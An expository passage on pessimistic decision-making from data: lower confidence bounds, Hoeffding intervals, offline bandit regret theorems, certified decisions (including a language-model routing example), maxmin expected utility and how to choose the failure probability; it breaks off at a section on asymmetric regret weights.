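# Setting the level of pessimism from data: confidence bounds, ambiguity sets and coverage levels

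## Choosing by a low estimate: the basic idea and a worked example

A decision rule is pessimistic when it ranks options by a low estimate of each one's value instead of the best estimate. People follow such rules informally when they trust a restaurant with four hundred good reviews over one with three perfect reviews. Statisticians make these rules exact by calculating from the data how far each estimate could plausibly lie above the truth, subtracting that amount (the penalty), and comparing the results.

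Such rules matter most when a decision has to rest on old records. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point to clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems. In all three, the system's environment includes people, accurate simulators are hard to build, and trying a bad idea can do real damage.

### Why the highest average can mislead

The simplest setting for the problem is a bandit, a choice among several options that each give a noisy reward with a fixed but unknown average. The name comes from slot machines, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gambler facing a row of them, each with its own payout rate. An option's true value is the average reward it would give over endless trials, but the gambler sees only the average over the trials so far. Regret is the true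 value of the best option minus the true value of the option chosen.

Choosing the option with the highest average so far works well when every option has plenty of data, but it can fail badly when some options have very little, even if the best option has a great deal. Chen and colleagues give an example with two options whose true values are 1 and 0, where every observation carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The dataset holds one observation of the bad option, and all the rest are of the good one. As the dataset grows, the good option's average settles close to 1, but the single observation of the bad option still has about a 16% chance of exceeding 1. The expected regret of choosing the highest average is therefore near 0.16 for large datasets, and Chen and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.075 however large the dataset becomes.

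*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar failure with bounded rewards. The best option always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of the others has only one recorded trial and that trial gave 1, its average is 1 and it ranks above the best option.

Underestimating an option does less harm than overestimating one. If the data make a bad option look even worse, nobody chooses it and nothing is lost. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) derive a two-part bound on regret that reflects this asymmetry. One part is small as long as at least one good option is not seriously underestimated. The other is small only if no option is much overestimated, which is far harder to achieve when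 there are many options and little data on most of them. The tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be worse than estimated is called the optimizer's curse, and one remedy is a penalty that grows as data get scarcer.

### Two options, one flip

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Option A has averaged 0.70 over 100 trials, and option B has averaged 0.62 over 400. Which should one choose?

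The reliability of an average is usually measured by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of a single reward divided by the square root of the number of trials, so four times the data halves it. The standard deviation here is unknown, but rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so the standard error is at most 0.05 for A and 0.025 for B. *Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* (2024) uses the same variance bound when the true noise level is unavailable.

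To turn this into a statement with a definite probability, one can use an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. For $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1, with true value $\mu$ and observed average $\hat\mu$,

$$P\left(|\hat\mu-\mu|\ge t\right)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for $t$ gives the half-width

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

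With probability at least 1−δ, the true value lies within this distance of the average. The lower end of the interval, $\hat\mu - t$, is a lower confidence bound (LCB), a number computed from the data so that it lies below the true value with a stated probability. That probability, 1−δ, is the bound's coverage. Coverage describes the procedure over many imagined datasets, so 95% coverage does not mean that A's true value has a 95% chance of exceeding its bound given these particular 100 trials. That claim would need a Bayesian posterior.

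For the two options, the bounds come out as follows.

| δ | A: half-width | A: LCB | B: half-width | B: LCB | Higher LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.122 | 0.578 | 0.061 | 0.559 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.136 | 0.564 | 0.068 | 0.552 | A |
| 0.012 | 0.160 | 0.540 | 0.080 | 0.540 | nearly tied |
| 0.01 | 0.163 | 0.537 | 0.081 | 0.539 | B |
| 0.001 | 0.195 | 0.505 | 0.097 | 0.523 | B |

The choice switches from A to B when δ falls below about 0.012. B has four times as many trials, so A's half-width is always twice B's. A's estimate is 0.08 higher than B's, so their lower bounds are equal when A's half-width is 0.16 and B's is 0.08.

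The same calculation can be done in standard errors. Hoeffding's half-width equals the largest possible standard error times a penalty multiplier of $\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}$, which is 2.72 at δ = 0.05 and 3.26 at δ = 0.01. The decision changes at a multiplier of 3.2, so these two values of δ lead to different decisions. Because δ enters only through a logarithm, cutting the allowed chance of error to a fifth widens the interval by 20%.

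A's lead is about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference between the two averages, so most people would still expect A to be better, and the flip is not evidence against that. Switching to B at δ = 0.01 raises the guaranteed level by about 0.001 and lowers the best estimate by 0.08. Whether that trade is ever sensible depends on what the guarantee is for.

The half-width may also be larger than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of the rewards but ignores how much they vary within it, and Chen and colleagues note that it is often conservative for this reason. If A's rewards all fell between 0.6 and 0.8, the standard error of its average would be at most 0.01, but the formula would still subtract 0.136 at δ = 0.05. Inequalities that use the variance can give a much smaller half-width in such cases.

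### Bounds that hold together

To compare options, we need all the relevant bounds to hold at once. By the union bound, the standard tool for this, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. If each of $k$ intervals fails with probability at most δ/$k$, all of them hold with probability at least 1−δ. The intervals need not be independent.

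In the example, Hoeffding's inequality puts at most δ/2 on each side of an interval. The two lower bounds in any row of the table therefore already hold together with probability at least 1−δ. If the upper ends must hold as well, the intervals have to be wider. Rashidinejad and colleagues use a penalty of this kind,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2k/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $k$ is the number of options and $n$ the number of trials of the option in question. With two options, this moves the flip from δ = 0.012 to about 0.024. With five options and an overall δ of 0.05, each interval gets a failure probability of 0.01, and B overtakes A although nothing about the data on A or B has changed.

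### Choosing once and learning online

Everything so far concerns a single choice from a fixed dataset. Most of the older theory of bandits concerns online learning, in which the decision maker chooses repeatedly and sees the reward each time, and regret is summed over all rounds. The standard rule there is to add the half-width to the average instead of subtracting it, and to choose the option with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB). If an option looks good only because it has had few trials, choosing it produces the data that correct the mistake. In the example, the UCB rule picks A at every δ, since A has both the higher average and the wider interval.

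Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, express both rules with a single parameter, α. Each option gets the score $\hat\mu+\alpha/\sqrt n$. A negative α gives an LCB rule, a positive α gives a UCB rule, and zero gives the plain average. For the two options here, A has the higher score whenever α is above −1.6. Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that as the penalty grows, the rule eventually selects whichever option has the most trials, regardless of their averages. Here it would select B, even if B had averaged 0.30.

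Pessimism can perform poorly when further trials are possible. A proof in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) uses an option that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a better one whose early results happened to be poor. The LCB rule selects the steady option, which provides no new data on the better one, so the rule makes the same choice in every later round. Over $T$ rounds the expected total regret is at least $0.15\,T\min(0.5,\,1/\sqrt m)$, where $m$ is the number of starting observations of the least-tried option, so the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With a fixed dataset and one decision, there are no later rounds that could benefit from what an optimistic choice reveals. Whether the option with the highest LCB is then the best choice is a separate question, and the theorems on it are more mixed than one might expect.

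### A lower bound is a worst case

Choosing the option with the highest LCB is the same as choosing the option with the best worst case. At δ = 0.05, A's interval runs from 0.564 to 0.836 and B's from 0.552 to 0.688. Together, the intervals form a rectangle of possible pairs of true values. The lowest value in the rectangle is 0.564 for A and 0.552 for B. These are the two LCBs, so both rules choose A.

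The identity also runs the other way, and this makes it useful far beyond two options. Take any confidence set Θ, meaning a set computed from the data that contains the true state of the world θ* with probability at least 1−δ. Write $V_\theta(a)$ for the value of option $a$ if the world were θ, and give each option its worst value in the set:

$$\underline V(a)=\min_{\theta\in\Theta}V_\theta(a).$$

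Whenever Θ contains θ*, the minimum cannot exceed the value at θ*. So with probability at least 1−δ, $\underline V(a)\le V_{\theta^*}(a)$ for every option simultaneously, and $\underline V(a)$ is an LCB. We don't need a union bound over the options, because all the bounds hold whenever Θ contains θ*.

Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets*, work this out for problems where the best option depends on the situation and rewards are linear in known features. They draw a set around the usual least-squares estimate, take the worst case inside it, and show that the result equals the estimated value minus a penalty, which is large for choices whose features the dataset represents poorly. The shape of the set determines how the penalty adds up across features. With a box-shaped set and a separate feature for each situation and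 option, the method reduces to the familiar LCB rule. Jiang and Xie apply the same step to sequences of decisions, where the set contains every value function that fits the data well enough.

With a rectangle, the corner where both values are lowest is the worst world for both A and B. Other shapes lack such a corner, so each option has its own worst world. The bounds remain valid, though using different worlds can look odd because only one is real.

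Choosing by the LCB guards against the worst value, and guarding against the worst regret can lead to a different choice. At δ = 0.01, someone who picks A could regret it by at most 0.701 − 0.537 = 0.164, which happens if B is at the top of its interval and A is at the bottom of its own. Someone who picks B could regret it by as much as 0.324. A person who wants to minimize the worst-case regret therefore picks A, even though the same intervals give B the higher LCB. Jiang and Xie give another bandit example in which the two criteria disagree.

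Methods that look different share this structure. Distributionally robust optimization takes the worst case over an ambiguity set, which is a set of probability distributions whose radius corresponds to the half-width. Conformal prediction produces a set of possible outcomes, and a decision maker can prepare for the worst one. A low posterior quantile is a Bayesian analogue of the LCB. Each method has a parameter that sets its degree of pessimism and a formula that links that parameter to data.

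The 500 trials alone cannot determine δ, because Hoeffding's inequality is equally valid at δ = 0.05, which leads to choosing A, and at δ = 0.01, which leads to choosing B. The choice of δ must also depend on something else, such as how serious an error would be, the number of options compared, a convention, or a test of how different settings perform.

The guarantee for A's low estimate of 0.564 assumes that the rewards are independent, that the process producing them doesn't change, and that nobody chose the number of trials by watching the results come in. If the trials ran in summer and the decision concerns winter, the formula still gives 0.564, but A's value in winter could be well below that.

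## What justifies choosing the highest lower bound

The most direct argument for the LCB rule is a short proof that its regret depends only on how precisely the data measure the best option. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$, $\hat\mu_i$ its average and $b_i$ the half-width of its interval. Let $*$ stand for the option that is truly best and $c$ for the one with the highest lower bound. If every interval contains its option's true value, then

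$$\begin{aligned}
\mu_*-\mu_c &\le \mu_*-(\hat\mu_c-b_c)\\
&\le \mu_*-(\hat\mu_*-b_*)\\
&\le 2b_*.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the chosen option is worth at least its lower bound, the second because no option has a higher lower bound than $c$, and the third because the best option is worth at most the upper end of its interval. The regret is therefore at most twice the half-width of the best option's interval. Xiao and colleagues believe this inequality was folklore before anyone published it, and they note that it holds for any problem of choosing from data.

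Options A and B have intervals with half-widths of 0.148 and 0.074, set so that all the intervals hold at once with probability 95%. The LCB rule picks A. If B is the better option, the regret is at most 0.148.

Similar steps give bounds for the other rules. If $g$ is the option with the highest average, its regret is at most $b_*+b_g$. If $u$ is the option with the highest upper bound, its regret is at most $2b_u$. Both bounds include the half-width of the chosen option, so they are weak when that option has few trials, even if the best option has many.

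The bound for LCB is weak when the best option has few trials. The same proof works with any option $i$ in place of the best one, and shows the regret is at most $(\mu_*-\mu_i)+2b_i$. So LCB has low regret if at least one good option has plenty of data.

### Every rule has a bad case

These bounds depend on how the data are divided among the options. Xiao and colleagues first analyze each rule's worst-case performance for a fixed number of trials $n_i$ of each of $k$ options. They assume true values between 0 and 1 and noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. They prove that for any rule, some set of true values makes the expected regret at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of trials of the least-tried option.

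They then consider all rules that rank options by $\hat\mu_i+\alpha/\sqrt{n_i}$, from LCB to UCB. Let $\beta=\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$. For every α between −β and β, the expected regret is at most

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{n_{\min}}},$$

where δ solves $\delta=\sqrt{32\log(k/\delta)/n_{\min}}$. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this shrinks at the same rate as the lower limit. Pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules are therefore all minimax optimal up to logarithms, meaning that no rule has a worst-case regret that shrinks much faster.

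This comparison is coarse. With two options and 1,000 trials of each, the upper bound is still 0.54, and rules can differ widely while staying below it. For example, suppose one option has so many trials that we know its value is 0.5. The other has a single trial, with normal noise of standard deviation 1, and its true value is either 0 or 1. At δ = 0.05, β is 2.72, and the expected regrets are as follows.

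| Rule | Little-tried option is worth 0 | Little-tried option is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest LCB | below 0.001 | 0.49 |
| Highest average | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Highest UCB | 0.49 | below 0.001 |

LCB almost never chooses the little-tried option, so it is nearly always right when that option is worse and nearly always wrong when it is better. UCB almost always chooses that option, so its results are the reverse.

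Xiao and colleagues use pairs of worlds like this to prove that no rule is optimal on every instance. They compare each rule with the best sensible rule for the same world, where "sensible" means that a rule's worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Without that restriction, a rule that always chose the first option would set an impossible standard whenever that option was best. In the two mirrored worlds, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, implies that choosing the highest average minimises the larger of the two regrets. But a sensible rule that leans towards one option has far less regret than this minimum in the world where that option is best. The ratio of the minimum to that rule's regret grows without limit as $n_{\min}$ increases, so no rule stays within a constant factor of the best sensible rule in every world. Rules with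 this kind of optimality do exist for online bandits.

The theorem concerns ratios of regrets, and the regrets themselves can be tiny. In the worlds used for the proof, the two options differ by at least 0.5. With 100 trials of each, choosing the highest average has an expected regret below one millionth, so a rule with a thousandth of that regret is no better in practice. The choice of rule matters in practice when some options have very few trials, as in the table.

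### Which records favour which rule

The bounds that Xiao and colleagues derive for particular worlds show what each rule needs to do well. LCB needs one good option with many trials. UCB needs a good option such that every worse option has many trials, since otherwise a bad option with a wide interval may have the highest upper bound. Choosing the option with the highest average requires both conditions, and when both hold, LCB and UCB also do well.

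They test this in simulations with 100 options whose true values fall from 1 in steps of 0.01, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. In one dataset, the best option receives 30% of the trials and the other 99 share the rest equally. In another, the tenth-best option receives the 30%. LCB has the lowest regret in both. In two further datasets, the best option, or a group of the ten best, receives a tiny share of the trials and the others share the rest equally. UCB has the lowest regret in both. Each result is an average over 500 runs.

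Both patterns can occur, but the one that favours UCB requires a more specific arrangement. Suppose that $m$ of the $k$ options, picked at random, have unlimited data and the others have one trial each. LCB has a smaller regret bound than UCB unless the well-tried options are exactly the $m$ worst. That exception has probability 1/2 with two options and $m=1$, and 1/252 with ten options and $m=5$. Since this compares only bounds, Xiao and colleagues also simulate up to 10,000 such problems for each number of options. With two options, LCB and UCB each perform best in about half of the problems, but the fraction in which LCB performs best quickly approaches 1 as the number of options grows.

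Real records aren't random in this way. If the people who made them were trying to choose well, at least one good option probably has many trials, which helps LCB. A record made under a rule that excluded the best treatment would hurt it.

There is also a more modest standard, which *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* proposes: the result of continuing to choose each option as often as the records do. LCB has a guarantee here that doesn't depend on how the trials are distributed. It falls short of any option $i$ by at most $2b_i$. If $b_i=q/\sqrt{n_i}$ for some constant $q$, then averaging over the $n$ records gives a shortfall of at most

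$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i n_i\frac{2q}{\sqrt{n_i}}=\frac{2q}{n}\sum_i\sqrt{n_i}\le 2q\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

An institution with a long record can therefore switch from its past practice to the LCB choice with little risk of doing much worse, even if it has hardly ever tried the best option.

Xiao and colleagues look for a standard that separates the rules more sharply. They divide the regret in each world by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value, defined as the smallest expected error a sensible estimator could achieve even if the best option were known. This error is of order $1/\sqrt{n_*}$, where $n_*$ is the number of trials of the best option. For LCB, the ratio is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the total number of trials and the constant may depend on the number of options. LCB is therefore nearly optimal by this criterion.

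For UCB and for choosing the highest average, the ratio of regret to the difficulty of estimating the best value can grow without limit. The proof uses two options whose values differ by 0.1, with one trial of the worse option and a growing number of trials of the better one. UCB chooses the worse option at least half the time, so its regret is always at least 0.05. The regret of choosing the highest average stays above about 0.046. The difficulty of estimating the best value falls towards zero as the trials of the better option increase.

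How much this supports pessimism depends on whether the weights are reasonable. They discount a large regret when the best option has few trials, which is when LCB does badly. One could instead divide the regret by the difficulty of estimating the worse options. The bound for UCB implies that UCB would then be nearly optimal, and LCB would fail when the best option had one trial and the others had thousands. Xiao and colleagues describe their result as a characterization of pessimism, which they say helps when the data contain enough information to predict the value of the best option.

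### When counting beats averaging

In some datasets, how often people chose each option is better evidence of which is best than the rewards are. Rashidinejad and colleagues model this by drawing the option in each of $N$ records at random, with fixed, unknown probabilities. Let $1/C$ be a lower limit on the best option's probability, so $C=1$ means every record contains the best option, and $C=10$ means each record has at least a one-in-ten chance of containing it.

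With the Hoeffding penalty, and if $N$ is at least $8C\log(1/\delta)$, the regret of LCB is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{C\log(2k/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least 1−2δ. This is the bound of twice the half-width again, with the number of trials of the best option set to half of the smallest number one would expect. The highest average has no such guarantee. For any $N$ of 500 or more, there are problems in which the best option has a 91% share and the expected regret of the highest average is still close to 0.3.

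If $C$ is at least 2, no rule can have a worst-case regret that shrinks faster than $\sqrt{C/N}$, so LCB is optimal up to a logarithm. But if the best option makes up more than half of the records on average, we can choose the most-tried option without looking at the rewards. The chance of missing the best option this way falls exponentially with $N$, whereas the regret bound for LCB shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. With a share of 80% and 100 records, the bound on the expected regret of choosing the most-tried option is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$.

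In the example from the first section, B accounts for 400 of the 500 trials. Someone who knew that past decision makers usually chose the best option should pick B, whatever the averages are. Without that knowledge, the count doesn't show that B is best, and the most-tried option can be a very bad choice if the best option's share of the trials is below one half.

No setting of δ makes LCB optimal in both cases. To match the exponential rate achieved by choosing the most-tried option, the penalty multiplier has to grow as a power of $N$. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, regret shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$ when the best option makes up only a sixth of the records. The right amount of pessimism thus depends on how often the best option appears in the records, which is hard to know without knowing which option is best.

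The conflict disappears in contextual bandits, where the best option depends on the situation. With two or more situations, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that a single LCB rule achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, for every value of $C$. This result concerns only rates. The proof uses a penalty of $\sqrt{2000\log(2Sk/\delta)/n}$, where $S$ is the number of situations and $n$ the number of trials of the option in that situation. With two situations, two options and δ = 0.05, the penalty exceeds the range of possible rewards until $n$ reaches about 10,000. Sequential problems, in which a choice also affects later situations, need further arguments.

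### Decisions that come with a guarantee

All of these results judge a rule by its regret. A decision maker might instead want a recommendation with a guarantee attached, such as "choose A, which is worth at least 0.56." For that purpose there is a more general argument for worst-case decisions. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, a paper they revised in October 2026, define a certified decision as an action $\hat a$ together with a number $R$, both computed from the data, such that

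$$P\big(L(\hat a,\theta)\le R\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

in every world that the model allows. Here $L$ is the loss, θ is the unknown state of the world and $R$ is the certificate. If the loss is 1 minus the value, a certificate of 0.44 guarantees a value of at least 0.56.

A confidence set always produces such a pair if one takes the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the set and reports that loss as $R$. Andrews and Chen's main theorem proves the converse, that for any certified decision, however the analyst arrived at it, some confidence set yields a worst-case decision with a certificate at least as good.

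The proof takes a few steps. Start with any certified decision $(\tilde a,\tilde R)$ and collect every θ for which the loss of $\tilde a$ is at most $\tilde R$. This collection contains the true θ exactly when the certificate holds, which has probability at least 1−δ, so it is a valid confidence set. Within it, the worst-case loss of $\tilde a$ is at most $\tilde R$ by construction. The action with the smallest worst-case loss in the set does at least as well. (If no action attains the minimum, one can come as close to it as one likes.)

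The theorem is a reason against the common practice of choosing the option with the highest average and then reporting its lower bound. If the intervals have different widths, choosing the highest lower bound from the same set never gives a worse guarantee and sometimes gives a better one. At δ = 0.01, choosing by average selects A and guarantees 0.537, while choosing by lower bound selects B and guarantees 0.539. Switching to B makes sense for someone who cares only about the guaranteed level.

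But the theorem does not determine which confidence set to use, and the set can change the decision. In the first section's table, each option's lower bound has the same chance of error. One could instead subtract the same amount from both averages. By Hoeffding's inequality, subtracting 0.152 keeps the total chance of error at 1%, nearly all of it from A's bound. The lower bounds are then 0.548 for A and 0.468 for B. So with the same data, δ and inequality, A is now the best choice, and its guarantee is higher than the 0.539 for B in the table.

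Subtracting the same penalty from every option's average never changes the ranking, so choosing the highest average is also a worst-case decision over a confidence set, as Andrews and Chen themselves point out. But with equal penalties, a single option with very few trials makes the penalty large for every option. Neither set is better for all data, and an analyst has to pick one before seeing the rewards, because reporting whichever guarantee turned out higher would raise the chance of error above 1%.

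Some simpler problems do have a best confidence set. If the unknown is a single number, and a higher number never makes any action worse, the most accurate lower confidence bound gives the best certificate. Suppose a planner has a normally distributed estimate of a treatment's effect and must decide whether to treat everyone. The optimal certified decision is to treat if the lower bound on the effect is above zero. If the planner measures loss by regret instead, this result no longer applies, and the worst-case decision over the usual two-sided interval is to treat whenever the estimate is above zero, regardless of δ.

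### Routing queries between language models

Andrews and Chen use certified decisions to choose which language model should answer users' queries. Their data are the August 24, 2026 scores from Arena, a leaderboard that scores models based on which of two answers users prefer. They treat the errors as normal and independent, and compare several ways to obtain a 95% guarantee. Some methods certify the model with the highest score, while others choose the model with the highest lower bound.

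On scores alone, all the methods select Claude Fable from the full list of 394 models and Kimi K3 from the 218 non-proprietary ones, and their guarantees differ by at most 4 points. Andrews and Chen then subtract an amount for price. They use market shares from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, to estimate that users will pay $9.24 per million tokens for 100 extra points. They also try half and twice the resulting weight on price.

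At the central weight on price, GLM 5.3 has the highest price-adjusted estimate among non-proprietary models. Mimo 2.5 is close behind and has a much smaller standard error, so the methods that maximize a lower bound choose it and obtain a better guarantee than the methods that certify GLM 5.3. Every method selects GLM 5.3 when the weight on price is halved and Mimo 2.5 when it is doubled. When proprietary models are included, every method selects Gemini 3.7 Flash at every weight.

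The choice of method changed the decision in one of eight comparisons, where two leading models, like A and B, had similar estimates but different precision. Here too, the tighter guarantee isn't evidence that the chosen option is better.

### Pessimism as a consequence of axioms

Andrews and Chen assume that people want guarantees. Another line of argument derives worst-case decisions from principles about preferences. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, characterized people who evaluate an act $f$ by

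$$J(f)=\min_{P\in\mathcal C}\int u(f)\,dP.$$

An act assigns an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, to each state of the world. The function $u$ measures utility, and $\mathcal C$ is a set of probability distributions over states, called priors. The maximin (or maxmin) expected utility rule evaluates each act by its lowest expected utility across the priors in $\mathcal C$.

A standard example shows why someone might want more than one prior. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, yet prefer to bet on the known urn. No single prior fits these preferences, because the chances of red and black in the unknown urn would both have to be below one half. A set of priors in which the chance of red runs from 0.3 to 0.7 can explain them, because each bet on the unknown urn has a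 lowest winning chance of 0.3.

Besides standard requirements such as transitivity, Gilboa and Schmeidler assume two axioms. Uncertainty aversion means that if a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. With the unknown urn, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a winning chance of one half, whatever the urn contains. Certainty-independence means that if a person prefers $f$ to $g$, and both are mixed in the same proportion with the same constant act (one that gives the same result in every state), the person must still prefer the mixture containing $f$. Classical expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any act, which rules out the benefit of hedging in the urn example.

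Let $\mathcal C$ contain every probability distribution over a confidence set Θ. An option's expected value is lowest under the distribution that puts all its weight on the point in Θ where the option does worst. This lowest expected value is therefore the option's worst value in Θ, which is its LCB.

The axioms do not require anyone to use this particular set, though. The theorem derives $\mathcal C$ from a person's preferences and shows that it is unique for those preferences, without using data or a failure probability. One person can satisfy every axiom with a wide set and another with a narrow one, and so can someone with a single prior, who is not pessimistic at all. Worst-case reasoning can therefore be coherent, but the degree of pessimism is still a matter of taste.

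### Were confidence sets made for this?

The economist Charles Manski questions this use of confidence sets. In *Econometrics for Decision Making* (2019), he observes that researchers have used them to describe how imprecise an estimate is, without reference to any decision. A decision maker should care about both how often a set misses the truth and how much harm a miss does, but coverage measures only the first.

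*Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* (Manski, 2019) shows the difference with a hypothetical medical example. Patients with a certain cancer live for one year on average with the standard treatment. A new treatment gives them either a third of a year or five years. Doctors adopt it only if a trial passes a conventional test, which wrongly accepts a worse treatment 5% of the time and wrongly rejects a better one 20% of the time. If the new treatment is worse, the expected regret is 5% of two-thirds of a year, or about 12 days. If it is better, the expected regret is 20% of four years, or about 290 days. The conventional test makes the less harmful error the rarer one, and swapping the two error rates would reduce the larger expected regret to about 73 days.

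Manski reports a comparison he made with Aleksey Tetenov of two rules for choosing a treatment after a trial with 145 patients per treatment and an outcome of success or failure. Choosing the treatment with the higher observed success rate has a maximum regret of 0.01, measured as a probability of success. Choosing the new treatment only if a conventional 5% test favours it has a maximum regret of 0.05. The second rule resembles a lower confidence bound (LCB) rule, since the test requires a lower bound on the new treatment's advantage to be above zero.

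Manski also objects to worst-case value as a goal. If whole decision rules are ranked before seeing data, by their lowest expected value over all possible worlds, the best rule often ignores the data entirely. The statistician Leonard Savage called this criterion "ultrapessimistic" in 1951. The LCB rule avoids the problem because a confidence set excludes worlds that fit the data badly. This also makes it different from the procedure in classical decision theory, so it needs its own justification. In 2019, Manski considered it an open question what follows from making decisions with confidence sets.

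Later work partly justifies choosing the highest lower confidence bound (LCB). Andrews and Chen show that such decisions give the best guarantees, and they bound the expected loss of a person who adopts a recommendation only when its certificate beats a safe alternative. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) derives decisions based on confidence sets from the requirement that plans made before seeing the data agree with choices made afterwards. Its applications use worst-case regret, so they do not directly support choosing the highest LCB.

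LCB may not suit other goals. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) argues that relying on lower bounds is "inherently flawed" for minimizing regret averaged over a posterior distribution. It proposes an algorithm that directly minimizes an upper bound on the regret, which outperformed earlier methods in the paper's experiments.

Manski expects confidence sets to be more useful for decisions if analysts drop the convention of fixing the coverage level in advance and instead judge each level by the results of the decisions it leads to.

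## Choosing the failure probability

Lowering the failure probability δ gives more protection against a false bound, but it can mean choosing an option with a lower estimated value. Suppose that, besides A and B, there is a safe option whose value is known to be 0.55. At δ = 0.05, A's lower bound is 0.564, so the LCB rule picks A. At δ = 0.01, the higher of A's and B's lower bounds is B's, at 0.539, so the rule picks the safe option. Lowering δ from 5% to 1% therefore replaces an option that has averaged 0.70 with one whose value is 0.55. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false bound would do.

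Most people choose the failure probability by convention. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, quote an international guideline for drug trials that gives the usual 5% limit on the probability of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis. The guideline lets this limit depend on the plausibility of the hypothesis and the desired impact of the results, but the quoted passage gives no formula relating the limit to the harm an error would do.

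### Very small failure probabilities

One response is to make δ so small that nobody has to worry about it. Under Hoeffding's inequality, this appears to add little pessimism. The penalty for a single lower bound is $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, so going from δ = 0.05 to one in a million multiplies it by only about 2.1. A's bound falls from 0.578 to 0.437, while the failure probability becomes 50,000 times smaller.

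Reducing the failure probability lowers the bound only modestly, but this depends on the assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that each use of A carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a disaster with a reward of −500, and that A otherwise averages 0.70. Its true value is then about 0.20. About 90% of datasets with 100 trials would contain no disaster, and in those the lower bound with a one-in-a-million failure probability would usually be near 0.44, far above the true value.

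Something similar happens when errors have no fixed limits and an analyst has to assume a shape for their distribution. A 5% bound needs a penalty of about 1.6 standard deviations under both a normal distribution and a heavier-tailed Student's t with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. A one-in-a-million bound needs 4.8 under the normal distribution and about 19 under the t. With 500 past errors, an analyst can roughly check the 5% figure, because about 25 of them should lie beyond it. Checking the one-in-a-million figure directly would take millions of errors, so the penalty for a tiny δ depends mostly on the tails the analyst assumes.

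### The cost of a failed guarantee

A better approach is to work out what a failure would cost. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and a safe default costs $C$. An analyst offers a certified decision with certificate $R$, and the decision maker adopts it only if $R\le C$. If the certificate holds, adopting costs no more than the default. If it fails, which has probability at most δ, the loss can be as high as 1, which is $1-C$ more than the default. Andrews and Chen conclude that

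$$\text{expected loss}\le C+\delta(1-C).$$

With $C=0.3$ and δ = 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.335. If we accept at most 0.01 of extra expected loss, the formula gives a δ of 0.01/0.7, or about 1.4%. If the default's loss is 0.9, the same tolerance allows a δ of 10%, because a failure can add at most 0.1 to the loss.

In the example with the safe option, loss is 1 minus value, so $C=0.45$. The extra expected loss is at most 0.0275 at δ = 0.05 and 0.0055 at δ = 0.01. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 removes 0.022 of worst-case expected loss and gives up an estimated gain of 0.15. Only someone who cares far more about the worst case than about the estimate would make that trade.

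Andrews and Chen also describe δ as an insurance premium. An analyst who trusts the certificate could sell a policy that pays 1 if the loss exceeds $R$, charge δ for it, and expect not to lose money.

But the bound on its own gives no reason to choose a positive δ, since always keeping the default gives a loss of exactly $C$. The choice must also take account of the possible gains, as a second bound from Andrews and Chen does. Under that bound, the expected loss is at most δ plus the average of the smaller of $R$ and $C$. Suppose $R$ would be 0.1 in half of all datasets and above 0.3 in the rest. With δ = 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, which is better than the default's 0.3. Lowering δ reduces the first term but raises the certificates, so the best value is somewhere in between. Finding it requires some idea of the certificates that the data are likely to produce.

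### The weights behind 5% and 1%

People who use a conventional level may not realize how heavily it weights one kind of error. *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (Tetenov, 2012) studies a planner who knows how well the current treatment works and has trial data on a new one. The planner can err by adopting a worse treatment or by rejecting a better one, and may weight regret from the first error $K$ times as heavily as regret from the second.

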